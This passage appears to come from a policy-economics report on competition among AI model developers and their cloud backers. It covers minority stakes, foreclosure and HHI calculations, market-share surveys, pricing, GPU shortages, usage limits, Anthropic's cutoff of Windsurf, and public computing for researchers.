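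These deals may also change who is willing to work for a startup or invest in one. Engineers often accept lower pay in return for shares that could become valuable. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this trade is less attractive if the founders can leave with most of the gains. Founders, by contrast, can take larger risks if a large firm is likely to hire them when their startup runs out of money.

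Investors can protect themselves better than ordinary employees with a few shares, who have no comparable power to negotiate. Hutchinson suggests that investors ask for a veto over any deal that has the effect of a sale, or for the right to hold an auction when someone proposes such a deal. They could also demand a share of the founders' future earnings, as Hollywood talent agents do. These terms would make it harder for founders to leave their investors behind.

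## Effects on competition between model developers

A hire-and-license deal can take a developer out of frontier competition within days. When a backer buys a stake instead, the developer stays in business, and any damage to competition is harder to see. To look for it, economists start with a theory of harm, an account of how an arrangement could leave customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice, and then test it against evidence.

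Critics of the partnerships mainly argue that they could harm competition in three ways. A backer could deny computing power to its partner's rivals, compete less hard against a developer it partly owns, or take so much of the largest developers' business that other cloud providers cannot grow. All three arguments depend on the cloud providers' overlapping roles as suppliers, distributors, investors and competitors. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also describes these roles.

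### When refusing a rival would pay

FTC staff wrote that a cloud provider with a stake in one developer "might consider limiting access to computing resources" for others, but gave no example of a provider doing so. This practice, known as foreclosure, would be profitable only if the provider gained more from the customers that rival developers lost than it gave up in cloud sales.

Suppose that a provider stops serving a rival of its partner, and the rival loses sales of S as a result. A share d₁ of those sales goes to the provider's own model and a share d₂ to its partner's. Each dollar of sales brings a profit of m. The provider owns a fraction α of its partner, so it counts only that fraction of the partner's extra profit. If L is the cloud profit it loses, refusing pays only if

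m × S × (d₁ + α × d₂) > L

As an illustration, suppose the rival buys $10 billion of computing a year, which earns the provider $4 billion in profit and supports $20 billion of the rival's sales. Half of each dollar of model sales is profit. The provider's own model is weak and attracts 5 percent of the lost sales, while its partner attracts 40 percent. If the provider owns 15 percent of the partner, it gains

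0.5 × $20 billion × (0.05 + 0.15 × 0.40) = $1.1 billion

The provider loses $4 billion by refusing its partner's rivals, far more than it gains through its minority stake in the partner. It would have to own 87.5 percent of the partner to break even. A minority stake therefore gives a backer a much weaker reason to refuse its partner's rivals than a full takeover would.

The result changes if other customers are waiting for the computing capacity, because L includes only profit that the provider cannot replace. In the table, a strong model attracts 25 percent of the lost sales instead of 5 percent, and a provider with waiting customers replaces three quarters of its lost profit.

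| Situation (billions of dollars) | Gain on own model | Share of partner's gain | Lost cloud profit | Does refusing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak own model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | No |
| Strong own model | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | No |
| Weak own model, other customers waiting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Barely |
| Strong own model, other customers waiting | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Strong own model, other customers waiting, but rival replaces three quarters of its computing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | No |

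The risk is greatest when a provider has a strong model of its own and computing is scarce. In a shortage, the provider loses little by refusing to supply a rival, and the rival has more difficulty finding another supplier. Of the three backers, Google fits these conditions best. Yet Google sells cloud computing to OpenAI and has supplied Meta with TPUs, so it has not refused its main competitors. It could still give itself priority when allocating new chips.

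The gain also depends on how quickly customers move. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47 percent of their companies had replaced the model in a working AI system. Of those, 70 percent needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13 percent found the change almost effortless. A rival that lost its computing power for a few days would therefore keep most of these customers, but many could leave if the loss lasted a year.

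A backer could also undermine the startup it funds. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI while developing its own models. Microsoft would now lose much of its AI revenue by doing so. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, estimates that OpenAI brought in about 70 percent of that revenue in the year to June 2026. The estimate is rough because Microsoft does not publish a full-year total for AI. OpenAI can also buy computing elsewhere now, so losing access to Microsoft's cloud would not necessarily stop it from competing.

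### Competing with a company you partly own

Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic carries no votes, so Google cannot order the company to compete less. But the stake gives Google itself a reason to hold back. If Gemini takes a customer from Claude, Google gains the profit on that customer and loses 13.4 percent of the profit that Anthropic would have made. A company that owns a non-voting share α of a rival does best by maximizing

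own profit + α × rival's profit

Economists can express this as a change in market concentration. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Ten companies with equal shares give an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

In the Cournot model, each company's profit margin equals its market share divided by ε. Here ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent. A company with a large share has more to lose when its own extra output pushes the price down, so it produces less relative to the size of the market and keeps a higher margin. If Google has share s₁ and Anthropic has share s₂, the stake makes Google count part of Anthropic's loss as well, and its margin becomes

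(s₁ + α × s₂) / ε

The average margin in the industry, weighted by market share, is the HHI divided by ε. Google's stake adds α × s₁ × s₂ to the top of that fraction, so it has the same effect as raising the HHI by that amount. If Google has 25 percent of the market and Anthropic has 30 percent, the increase is

0.134 × 25 × 30 = about 100 points

Google would then behave as if it had 29 percent of the market instead of 25. If ε is 2, its margin would rise from 12.5 percent to 14.5 percent, and the industry's average margin would rise by half a percentage point. A full merger of the two companies would add 2 × 25 × 30, or 1,500 points, because the merged company would count all the profit on both products when setting the output of either.

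Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Google's stake in this example raises the HHI by almost exactly 100 points, but the comparison is loose. US authorities chose the threshold for mergers, which end all competition between the two companies, while the stake leaves Anthropic's own incentives unchanged. The formula also treats Gemini and Claude as interchangeable.

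The result also depends heavily on market shares. The report *2026* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates what businesses spend on AI. According to a Chinese news article on that report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), Google had 9 percent of spending on language model APIs and Anthropic had 55 percent. With these shares, the stake adds only 66 points, compared with 113 using the report's shares for a year earlier, which were 21 percent for Google and 40 percent for Anthropic.

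The figure is small for Amazon and Microsoft because few businesses buy the two companies' own models. If Microsoft's models had 2 percent of the market and OpenAI's had 31 percent, Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI would add 17 points.

However, the formula does not account for a model that a backer decides not to build. At least one cloud provider in the FTC study saw its partnership as an alternative to developing its own models. Its executives agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in its partner. This is the most direct public evidence that an investment weakened a backer's own effort to compete.

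Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees such arrangements as an efficient division of labor, in which large platforms supply money and computing while developers supply expertise. Whether customers lose depends on what the provider would otherwise have built with the money. Amazon and Microsoft both struggled to build a frontier model, so one more attempt might have added little. The restraint on in-house development also seems to have faded. Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026, and Amazon's chief executive said that developing models in-house helps it control costs, as 陆 reports.

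Google's commercial ties to Anthropic probably weaken its incentive to compete more than its shares do. In the earlier marketplace example, each $100 sale brought the provider a $16 fee and $40 in computing sales, and left the developer $44. If the provider earns 40 percent on computing, that is another $16. A 13.4 percent share of the developer's $44 adds about $6, for a total of about $38. If the customer had chosen the provider's own model, the provider would have earned $76, which is the full $100 minus $24 in computing costs.

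Google would therefore give up about $38 when Claude won that customer, compared with $76 if it had no ties to Anthropic. Only $6 of the difference comes from the shares, so selling the stake would do little to make Google compete harder with Claude. Ending the marketplace and computing sales would do more, but would also take away services that Anthropic needs.

### Rival clouds and the largest customers

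Exclusive contracts can also harm competition between cloud providers. A provider can borrow for a large data center much more easily with a long-term order from one large developer than with hundreds of small orders. FTC staff pointed out that terms tying a developer to one provider limit other providers' access to such customers, and therefore their ability to expand. If those providers stay small, every developer has fewer places to buy computing.

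This theory fit the facts well for the more than five years when OpenAI, the best-known developer, bought all its computing from Azure and no other provider could win its business. It fits much less well in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both have large contracts with other suppliers, partly because they needed more computing than their backers could build.

The improvement may not last. If Anthropic's growth slowed, its minimum commitments to its backers would leave little new business for other clouds.

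### Market shares

According to Menlo Ventures, OpenAI had 50 percent of the market for models at the end of 2023, and Anthropic had 12 percent. In 2024, OpenAI's share fell to 34 percent and Anthropic's rose to 24 percent, according to the firm's figures quoted in Willison (2024). Some customers had moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. By the middle of 2025, Anthropic led with 32 percent to OpenAI's 25 percent (Menlo Ventures, 2025).

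The mid-2025 figures measure how much businesses used each model. The newer ones measure spending, so the two are not strictly comparable. On the spending measure, 岳 reports these changes:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

The three largest developers' shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,770 in 2025 and 4,067 in 2026. The market became much more concentrated in a year, mainly because customers bought more from a developer that had been a distant challenger in 2023. Google lost more than half its share to companies that buy computing from it. If Google had been foreclosing these rivals, its share would normally have risen. The loss could reflect a deliberate decision to compete less with Anthropic, but it could also reflect a weaker product.

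Other surveys rank the developers very differently. The investment firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of business spending on models at about 56 percent in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. The sample was 100 chief information officers at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. They expected OpenAI's share to be 53 percent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each.

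That survey and Menlo's 2025 estimate cover nearly the same period, but OpenAI's share is twice as large in one as in the other. Part of the gap may arise because Menlo's figure covers only API spending. Each investor also owns shares in the company its survey ranks first, which is a good reason not to rely on either survey alone.

Two surveys by the news site VentureBeat had different leaders. In August 2026, 33 percent of the companies that named a main platform for building AI agents chose OpenAI, 24 percent chose Google and 11 percent chose Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). A month later, 68 percent of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini in production and 41 percent used OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). The Google figure includes cloud customers who may not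 use Gemini.

Card and expense records avoid some of the problems with surveys. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was recovering against Anthropic among US companies, based on data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards. In Menlo's figures, OpenAI also gained share during the year, though less than Anthropic did.

The surveys all show a few developers dominating the market, but they differ on which one leads. A 56 percent share for OpenAI alone would add 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies hold 70 percent of the $34 billion market in coding, the largest business use of AI.

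### Prices

The OECD found that quality-adjusted prices, or what customers pay for the same capability, have fallen steeply. This would be unlikely if the partnerships had seriously weakened competition. Prices have fallen especially quickly for open-weight models. According to 岳, their average price fell by about two-thirds in the year to September 2026, to $0.13 per million tokens. The average for closed models was about $0.70.

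Some customers still use more expensive models. Over the same year, open-weight models rose from 11 to 19 percent of the tokens that US companies used, but fell from 6 to 4 percent of their spending on models. The price gap explains these figures well, since at the average prices of open and closed models, 19 percent of tokens from open models would cost about 4 percent of the total.

Estimates of open models' share of AI work vary widely. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the data company Databricks found open models' share of business tokens rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* cites a Mozilla report that gives them about a third of the world's AI work and 4 percent of the money. Businesses can therefore move a lot of work away from the leading developers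 without reducing those developers' revenue by nearly as much.

List prices for the best models still differ greatly. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $4.25 from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, $12 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, $25 from Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 from Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Customers evidently did not consider these models equivalent, because in the Bertrand competition that Korinek and Vipra saw in 2024, nobody could charge several times a rival's price for an equivalent product.

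PitchBook argues that the price of a token is almost no guide to the cost of a finished task, because an agent may need many attempts. A model priced at $6 for a given number of tokens costs as much per task as a $30 model if it uses five times as many tokens, before counting the time spent checking failures. Agents already account for 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, so reliability now matters to a large part of the market.

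Google's prices give no sign that it held back from competing with Anthropic. Gemini's list price was less than half that of Claude Opus. This is only weak evidence, because Google may have charged less for a model that customers valued less, and large customers often negotiate discounts. The evidence on competition is better for the market as a whole. Developers compete hard to supply any given level of capability, but a developer that gets ahead can charge a high price until others catch up.

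### Entry, and the risk of a permanent leader

A market tips when one company's lead reinforces itself until competitors cannot catch up. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study of early competition in AI, reviews how this happened with earlier digital platforms. It draws on research by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright on data feedback loops, in which a company with more users collects better data, improves its product and attracts still more users. Customers may then stay with that company even if a competitor offers something better.

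Korinek and Vipra think this risk is real for AI models but smaller than it was for platforms. A social network becomes more useful to a person when their friends join, whereas one ChatGPT user gains little from another. User data helps improve models, but it is not the main reason they get better. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company that is behind can benefit more from new data than the leader if each addition helps less than the one before.

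A greater concern is a feedback loop that platforms did not have. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one. If its rivals have only weaker tools, its lead may grow with each generation. A developer can keep its newest model for its own staff while selling an older one, so rivals' access to products on the market does not fully solve this problem.

So far, the lead has changed often. Anthropic briefly led a popular ranking in March 2024, and Google took first place in August before OpenAI regained it with an update. In Menlo's figures, the lead moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within two years. Among customers who switched, in the survey that Willison quoted, 46 percent named security and safety as a reason, 44 percent named price and 42 percent named performance, so a small lead in capability may not be enough to keep customers.

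In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predict a concentrated market for models, with startups mostly confined to building applications on top of them, much as independent developers build apps for smartphones. They expect rivals to learn how to build good models, because neither patents nor secrecy will hold them back for long. But new developers also need complementary assets, such as computing power, private data and systems for serving customers, and large companies control most of these.

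The prediction of concentration has held up well, but the prediction that startups would be confined to applications has been less accurate, since two startups lead the market for models. Their success still partly fits the theory, because both got the complementary assets they lacked from large companies.

Azoulay and colleagues also hoped that Meta might act as a "rogue" technology giant and keep the market open by releasing its models freely. 岳 reports that by September 2026, Meta's Llama received only 7 percent of US companies' spending on open-weight models, while Chinese developers received 89 percent, including 61 percent for Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot itself has large backers, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Korinek and Vipra.

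These entrants have made cheap, capable models easy to get. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* argues that open models have substantially lowered barriers to entry, and a company can now start building an application on one at little cost. But 61 percent of a 4 percent share is only about 2.4 percent of US companies' spending on models, so the entrants have been much more successful at lowering prices than at taking revenue from the leaders.

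Slower growth in AI spending could make it even harder for new developers to enter the market. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on AI rose by only 1.65 percent in October 2026 in Ramp's data. At that rate, spending would grow by about 22 percent in a year, much more slowly than training costs have grown recently. One month is weak evidence, but if the gap lasted, the market could support fewer frontier developers.

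*Competition between AI foundation models* (Schrepel and Pentland, 2025) describes "strong, dynamic competition" but warns that a handful of companies could still freeze the market. The evidence from 2026 supports both claims.

### Did the backers create the competition?

Microsoft's money made OpenAI a serious competitor to Google. Amazon then helped Anthropic compete with OpenAI, and Google also funded Anthropic, although Anthropic's Claude competes with Google's Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic now receive 86 percent of API spending, according to Menlo's latest figures. Without their backers, at least one of them would probably have run out of money before revenue from customers covered its computing costs. *AI Partnerships and Competition*, a paper from the US research center ICLE, argues that such partnerships often help competition by giving startups money, infrastructure and customers,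 and finds little evidence that they have caused harm.

The partnerships may also reduce prices by limiting double markups. A cloud provider adds a markup to the price of computing, and the developer adds another to the price of the model. Korinek and Vipra note that a single company supplying both would add only one markup. Suppose that customers buy 100 − P units of a model at a price of P dollars, and the computing for each unit costs the provider $20. If the provider and the developer each set the price that maximizes their own profit, the provider charges the developer $60 per unit and the customer pays $80. A single company would charge the customer $60 and sell twice as many units.

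A provider with a small stake in the developer gains only part of this benefit. With a 15 percent stake, its most profitable choice is to lower its price for computing to about $57, and the customer pays about $78. The stake alone does little to reduce prices or make foreclosure profitable. The discounts that backers negotiate with their partners probably matter more.

Backers now invest in several competing developers. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, while Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. This weakens the argument that backers will foreclose competition, because a backer that cut off one developer to help another would damage its own investment. According to 陆, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in one quarter of 2026.

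Owning stakes in competing developers also gives backers a new reason to dislike fierce competition. Suppose a company owns 15 percent of each of two developers. If one takes $1 billion of profit from the other, the investor loses nothing overall. If a price war costs the two developers $2 billion between them, the investor's share of the loss is $300 million. Without voting rights, it cannot order either developer to raise prices, but it supplies both with computing and knows a great deal about both businesses. *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, by Stucke and Ezrachi, warns more generally about companies that extend their power from one layer of the industry to the next. There is no public evidence that a backer has used its position to soften competition between two developers.

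Developers have tried to keep their backers from helping competitors. Korinek and Vipra report that when OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it insisted that investors, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals. If every large investor had agreed and complied, OpenAI's competitors would have had far fewer sources of funding. By November 2026 Nvidia had bought shares in Anthropic, so the restriction either ended or did not cover that purchase.

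The backers therefore have a strong case for their investment, but a weaker one for every term attached to it. A fair comparison would consider the same money on less restrictive terms, as well as no money. In 2019, when OpenAI had no mass-market product, Microsoft might have refused to invest without exclusivity. In 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion even though OpenAI remained free to buy computing from Amazon's competitors. A developer with as many customers as OpenAI no longer needs to accept a single supplier to attract a backer.

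## Who else gets computing power and models

OpenAI and Anthropic can bargain with several cloud providers because every provider wants their orders. Smaller developers have much less to offer. Companies that build applications on someone else's model depend in turn on its developer, and university researchers have neither large budgets nor products to sell.

### Computing for smaller developers

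The 2023 GPU shortage was hardest on companies that needed a little computing power for a short time. One cloud provider in the FTC study wrote internally that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups". These startups wanted bursts of GPU capacity to train or fine-tune a model and could not commit to long contracts. Waits on the major clouds lasted several months, and one developer told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance.

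Some startups took the long contracts anyway. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the cloud company Nebius, said on a panel held by the technology news site The Information that they had signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would still exist when the contracts ended.

Supply later eased, but by the spring of 2026 it was tight again. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100 or H200 chips, which were no longer Nvidia's newest, and half of the providers it asked had none left. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come into service before August or September. Some of those with chips were subletting parts of their clusters.

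Prices rose accordingly. The rent for an H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose around 30 percent between November 2025 and April 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Amazon had nearly sold out of its Trainium2 chips. An hour on one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The same article reports that the neocloud CoreWeave began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. That change may matter more to a small company than the price.

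Suppose a startup needs 64 Blackwell chips for one month to fine-tune a model. At $4.08 per chip per hour, it would pay about $188,000. Renting the same chips for three years would cost $6.9 million at that price, and $3.4 million even at half of it. A company that has raised $5 million could easily afford one month but not a three-year contract.

Cloud providers kept much of the scarce capacity for themselves and their largest customers. The Information reported in April 2026 that Microsoft and others were diverting GPUs to internal teams and bigger clients, and that even well-funded startups were struggling to get them. Digital Today, a Korean news site, compares this with early 2023, when cloud companies reserved capacity for their own needs and for key customers such as OpenAI. The growth of large developers such as Anthropic contributed to the 2026 shortage, which made computing power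 harder to get for startups that might one day compete with them.

Microsoft was still short of computing power in July. Its executives told Business Insider that Copilot, its own AI assistant, got capacity before Azure's customers did (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). This is unusually direct evidence that a provider put its own product first. A startup that cannot train its model is harmed whatever the provider's motive, but this is not evidence of an attempt to weaken rivals. A provider with too few chips has ordinary reasons to protect a product it has already sold and to prefer customers who sign for years.

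At the end of 2026, some AI startups were short of computing power while others had more than they needed. In November, startups that rent computing power from cloud firms and resell it were finding it harder to get enough, and some had begun to buy their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported, citing brokers who arrange these rentals, that other AI startups had rented too much and were quietly trying to rent out the excess. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, and that prices for multi-year rentals are falling.

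Faisal reads the resale market as an early warning that the industry has built too much. That may be right, but long contracts would leave some servers idle even in a shortage. A startup that trains a model for four months and then spends two months studying the results needs its chips only two thirds of the time, but under a three-year contract it pays for them throughout. Resale could turn that idle time into the short rentals that small developers could not find in 2023. So far, the evidence for a resale market comes from a few brokers, who benefit if people believe it exists.

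### Building on someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products send each request to a model developer's API and pay by the token instead of training their own model. This spares them the cost of training, but the developer can raise its prices, limit their usage, withdraw a model they have built on, or launch a competing product.

A developer might want to compete with its customers because it can earn more by selling to their users directly. For example, an application company might charge its users $20 a month and pay the developer $12 for the tokens each of them uses. If serving those tokens costs the developer $6, it earns $6 a month from each user. It would earn $14 if the same person bought a similar $20 product from the developer instead.

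The developer could also stop supplying the application. If a share *d* of the application's users then moved to the developer's own product, this would pay as long as

14 × *d* > 6, or *d* > 43%

Cutting off the application would normally be a considerable risk for the developer, because the application could switch to another company's model and keep most of its users. The risk is much smaller in a shortage. The developer can sell the same capacity to someone else for $12, so it loses nothing by cutting off the application and gains from every user who moves.

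When a developer raises its price, the amount the application company keeps can also fall by a larger percentage than the increase. If the developer raises its price by 25 percent, the application company's cost per user goes from $12 to $15 and the amount it keeps falls from $8 to $5, a drop of 37.5 percent. The developer's own product faces no such increase.

Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, offers Anthropic's models but also competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. In early 2026 it tried to raise billions of dollars, and many of the largest investors turned it down. Weeks later it gave SpaceX, which owns a model developer and very large data centers, an option to buy it for $60 billion. Cursor had wanted to stay independent long enough to raise money for itself. The Information reports that Anthropic and the cost of computing were major factors in the deal.

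### Usage limits

An AI developer that runs short of computing power has to ration it, which quickly affects its customers. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and saw closer to eightyfold. In *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, Gergely describes the months before this, when programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse and that Anthropic was banning company accounts without warning. One subscriber lost access to Claude Code a few days after paying for a plan that included it. Gergely suspects, without confirmation, that the shortage explains some of this, since each change reduced the load on Anthropic's servers.

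The link between chips and usage limits was much clearer when Anthropic then rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. In the same announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code subscribers' five-hour usage limits and substantially raised the API limits for its Opus models.

Limits can also fall again. In August, Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25 percent from September 14. But a temporary increase of 50 percent was already in force, so a subscriber with a standard allowance of 100 units would go from 150 units to 125. Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the notice several times before he saw that this was a 17 percent cut, though Anthropic acknowledged the cut in the notice's second paragraph.

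Some customers have sued Anthropic over how it describes its usage limits. In November a US judge let key claims proceed over its advertising of "5x or 20x more usage" for the Claude Max plan and dismissed others, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The ruling only allows the customers to try to prove their case.

More rationing is possible if data centers are late. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it uses so many suppliers. But if projects slip, it would have to pass the shortage on to customers, by limiting usage or making new customers wait, or buy more expensive computing elsewhere.

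Access can also depend on where a customer is located. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but many Chinese businesses found ways to use them. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. The Information expected this requirement to cause trouble for Chinese founders.

### How Windsurf lost access to Claude

Windsurf made a programming tool that let users choose among models from several companies. It competed with Anthropic's Claude Code but recommended Claude, which many programmers then considered the best model for writing code. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

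In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut off nearly all of the startup's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at length before answering. Windsurf could still buy some capacity from other companies that host these models, but not enough for all its users at such short notice, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), published under the name of its later owner, Cognition.

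Windsurf removed the three models for users on its free plan and those trying its paid one. They could still use Claude by connecting their own Anthropic account to Windsurf and paying Anthropic directly. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was available only this way. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to switch.

Windsurf's account of what was at stake differed from Anthropic's. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude. It feared that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf".

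Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply OpenAI with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to prevent OpenAI from obtaining large amounts of Claude's output through Windsurf and learning from it, a motive Kaplan did not mention.

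Both of Kaplan's reasons are plausible. A company that can't serve everyone will naturally favor customers it expects to keep. But no sale had taken place, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew. Anthropic therefore acted against a customer because of who might own it later.

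OpenAI never bought Windsurf, and in July Google hired Windsurf's leaders. On July 16, about six weeks after the cutoff, all of Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Kaplan's statement that the reported sale mattered most, since Anthropic's shortage of computing power did not end that month. New capacity from Amazon may also have made it easier to restore access.

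Windsurf survived the six weeks because it offered other models and could get some Claude capacity through other hosts, such as cloud marketplaces. A company that used only Anthropic's own API would have had neither option. In this case Anthropic was the supplier, and it restricted a customer that competed with it, giving a business reason that a cloud provider could also give. Critics worry that Amazon or Google might one day put similar pressure on Anthropic, which is both their customer and their competitor, but there is no public evidence that either has done so.

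In January 2026 Anthropic also banned developers at xAI from using Claude, which they had been accessing through Cursor. Gergely notes that leading developers commonly refuse to let rivals use their models. Anthropic still rented xAI's data center four months later. It badly needed computing power, which xAI's owner could supply and Windsurf could not.

Short contracts are part of the problem. Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's business customers can leave with little notice, but customers who make no commitment may not have a guaranteed supply. A long contract with guaranteed capacity would protect an application company better, but would also tie it to one model in a market where the best model changes often.

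### Universities and public computing

In 2017 a university department could have afforded the machine with eight GPUs on which Google's researchers trained the Transformer. Within a few years, academic researchers could no longer match the largest experiments. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023), published in the journal Science, measured the change:

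- Industry built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021.
- About 21 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70 percent did in 2020.
- Papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 percent of those at leading conferences in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020.

Academics were still writing most of the papers when they had almost stopped building the largest models. Ahmed and colleagues worried that companies would choose research questions for their commercial value, and that few people outside industry could check the results or develop alternatives.

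Later figures show the same division. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, while universities remained the leading source of highly cited research. Notable models are a broader category than the largest models, so the 60 percent figure for 2023 does not mean that universities had caught up after 2021.

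The gap affects teaching as well as research. FTC staff wrote that the skills needed to build large models may be hard to acquire outside the big developers and cloud companies. One company in their study believed that "only a few groups in the world" understood how to train a large language model. Professors who have never had the computing power to train one can't easily teach students how.

Governments have tried to provide some computing power. In January 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers computing, data and software at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later. Nvidia contributed $30 million in technology to the pilot, and Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits. American academics who wanted an alternative to the large companies were therefore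 relying partly on donations from them.

By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", centers that give researchers, startups and small companies access to public supercomputers. One of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Commission also proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

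The table compares the computing power in these projects with what Anthropic rents from a single supplier. It does not account for differences between chip generations, which can be large.

| Site | Accelerators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | Researchers and companies across Europe |
| One planned European gigafactory | About 100,000 | Researchers and companies across Europe |
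| SpaceX's Colossus 1 | More than 220,000 | Anthropic |

The gap between public and private budgets is wider than the gap in chips. The $2.6 billion proposed for NAIRR over six years would have paid for about 24 days of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. The €20 billion for European gigafactories is less than 3 percent of the $895 billion in spending that Anthropic had committed to as of early November. No public program on this scale could pay for a series of frontier models.

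Most academic research doesn't need that much. JUPITER could give 375 research teams 64 chips each at the same time, which is enough for many useful experiments. Careful engineering also helps. In *$100K or 100 Days*, a study of what academics can do with ordinary university equipment, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) found that the small language model Pythia-1B could be trained on four GPUs in 18 days. Its developers had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days.

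Public computing is a reasonable way to support research on how models work, how they fail and how to make them cheaper, but it is poorly suited to creating an independent competitor to Anthropic or Google. Researchers who want to study the most capable models still have to use a company's API. They cannot see the weights, and the company may withdraw the model before anyone has repeated their experiments.

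### What open-weight models offer

Open-weight models remove some of these obstacles. Users can run a downloaded model for as long as they like, fine-tune it on private data and examine its internal calculations. No supplier can change the price, impose a usage limit or cut off access because of a takeover rumor. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap makes little difference for summarizing documents or sorting customers' emails, but it may be decisive for a company like Windsurf, whose users can see at once which tool writes better code.

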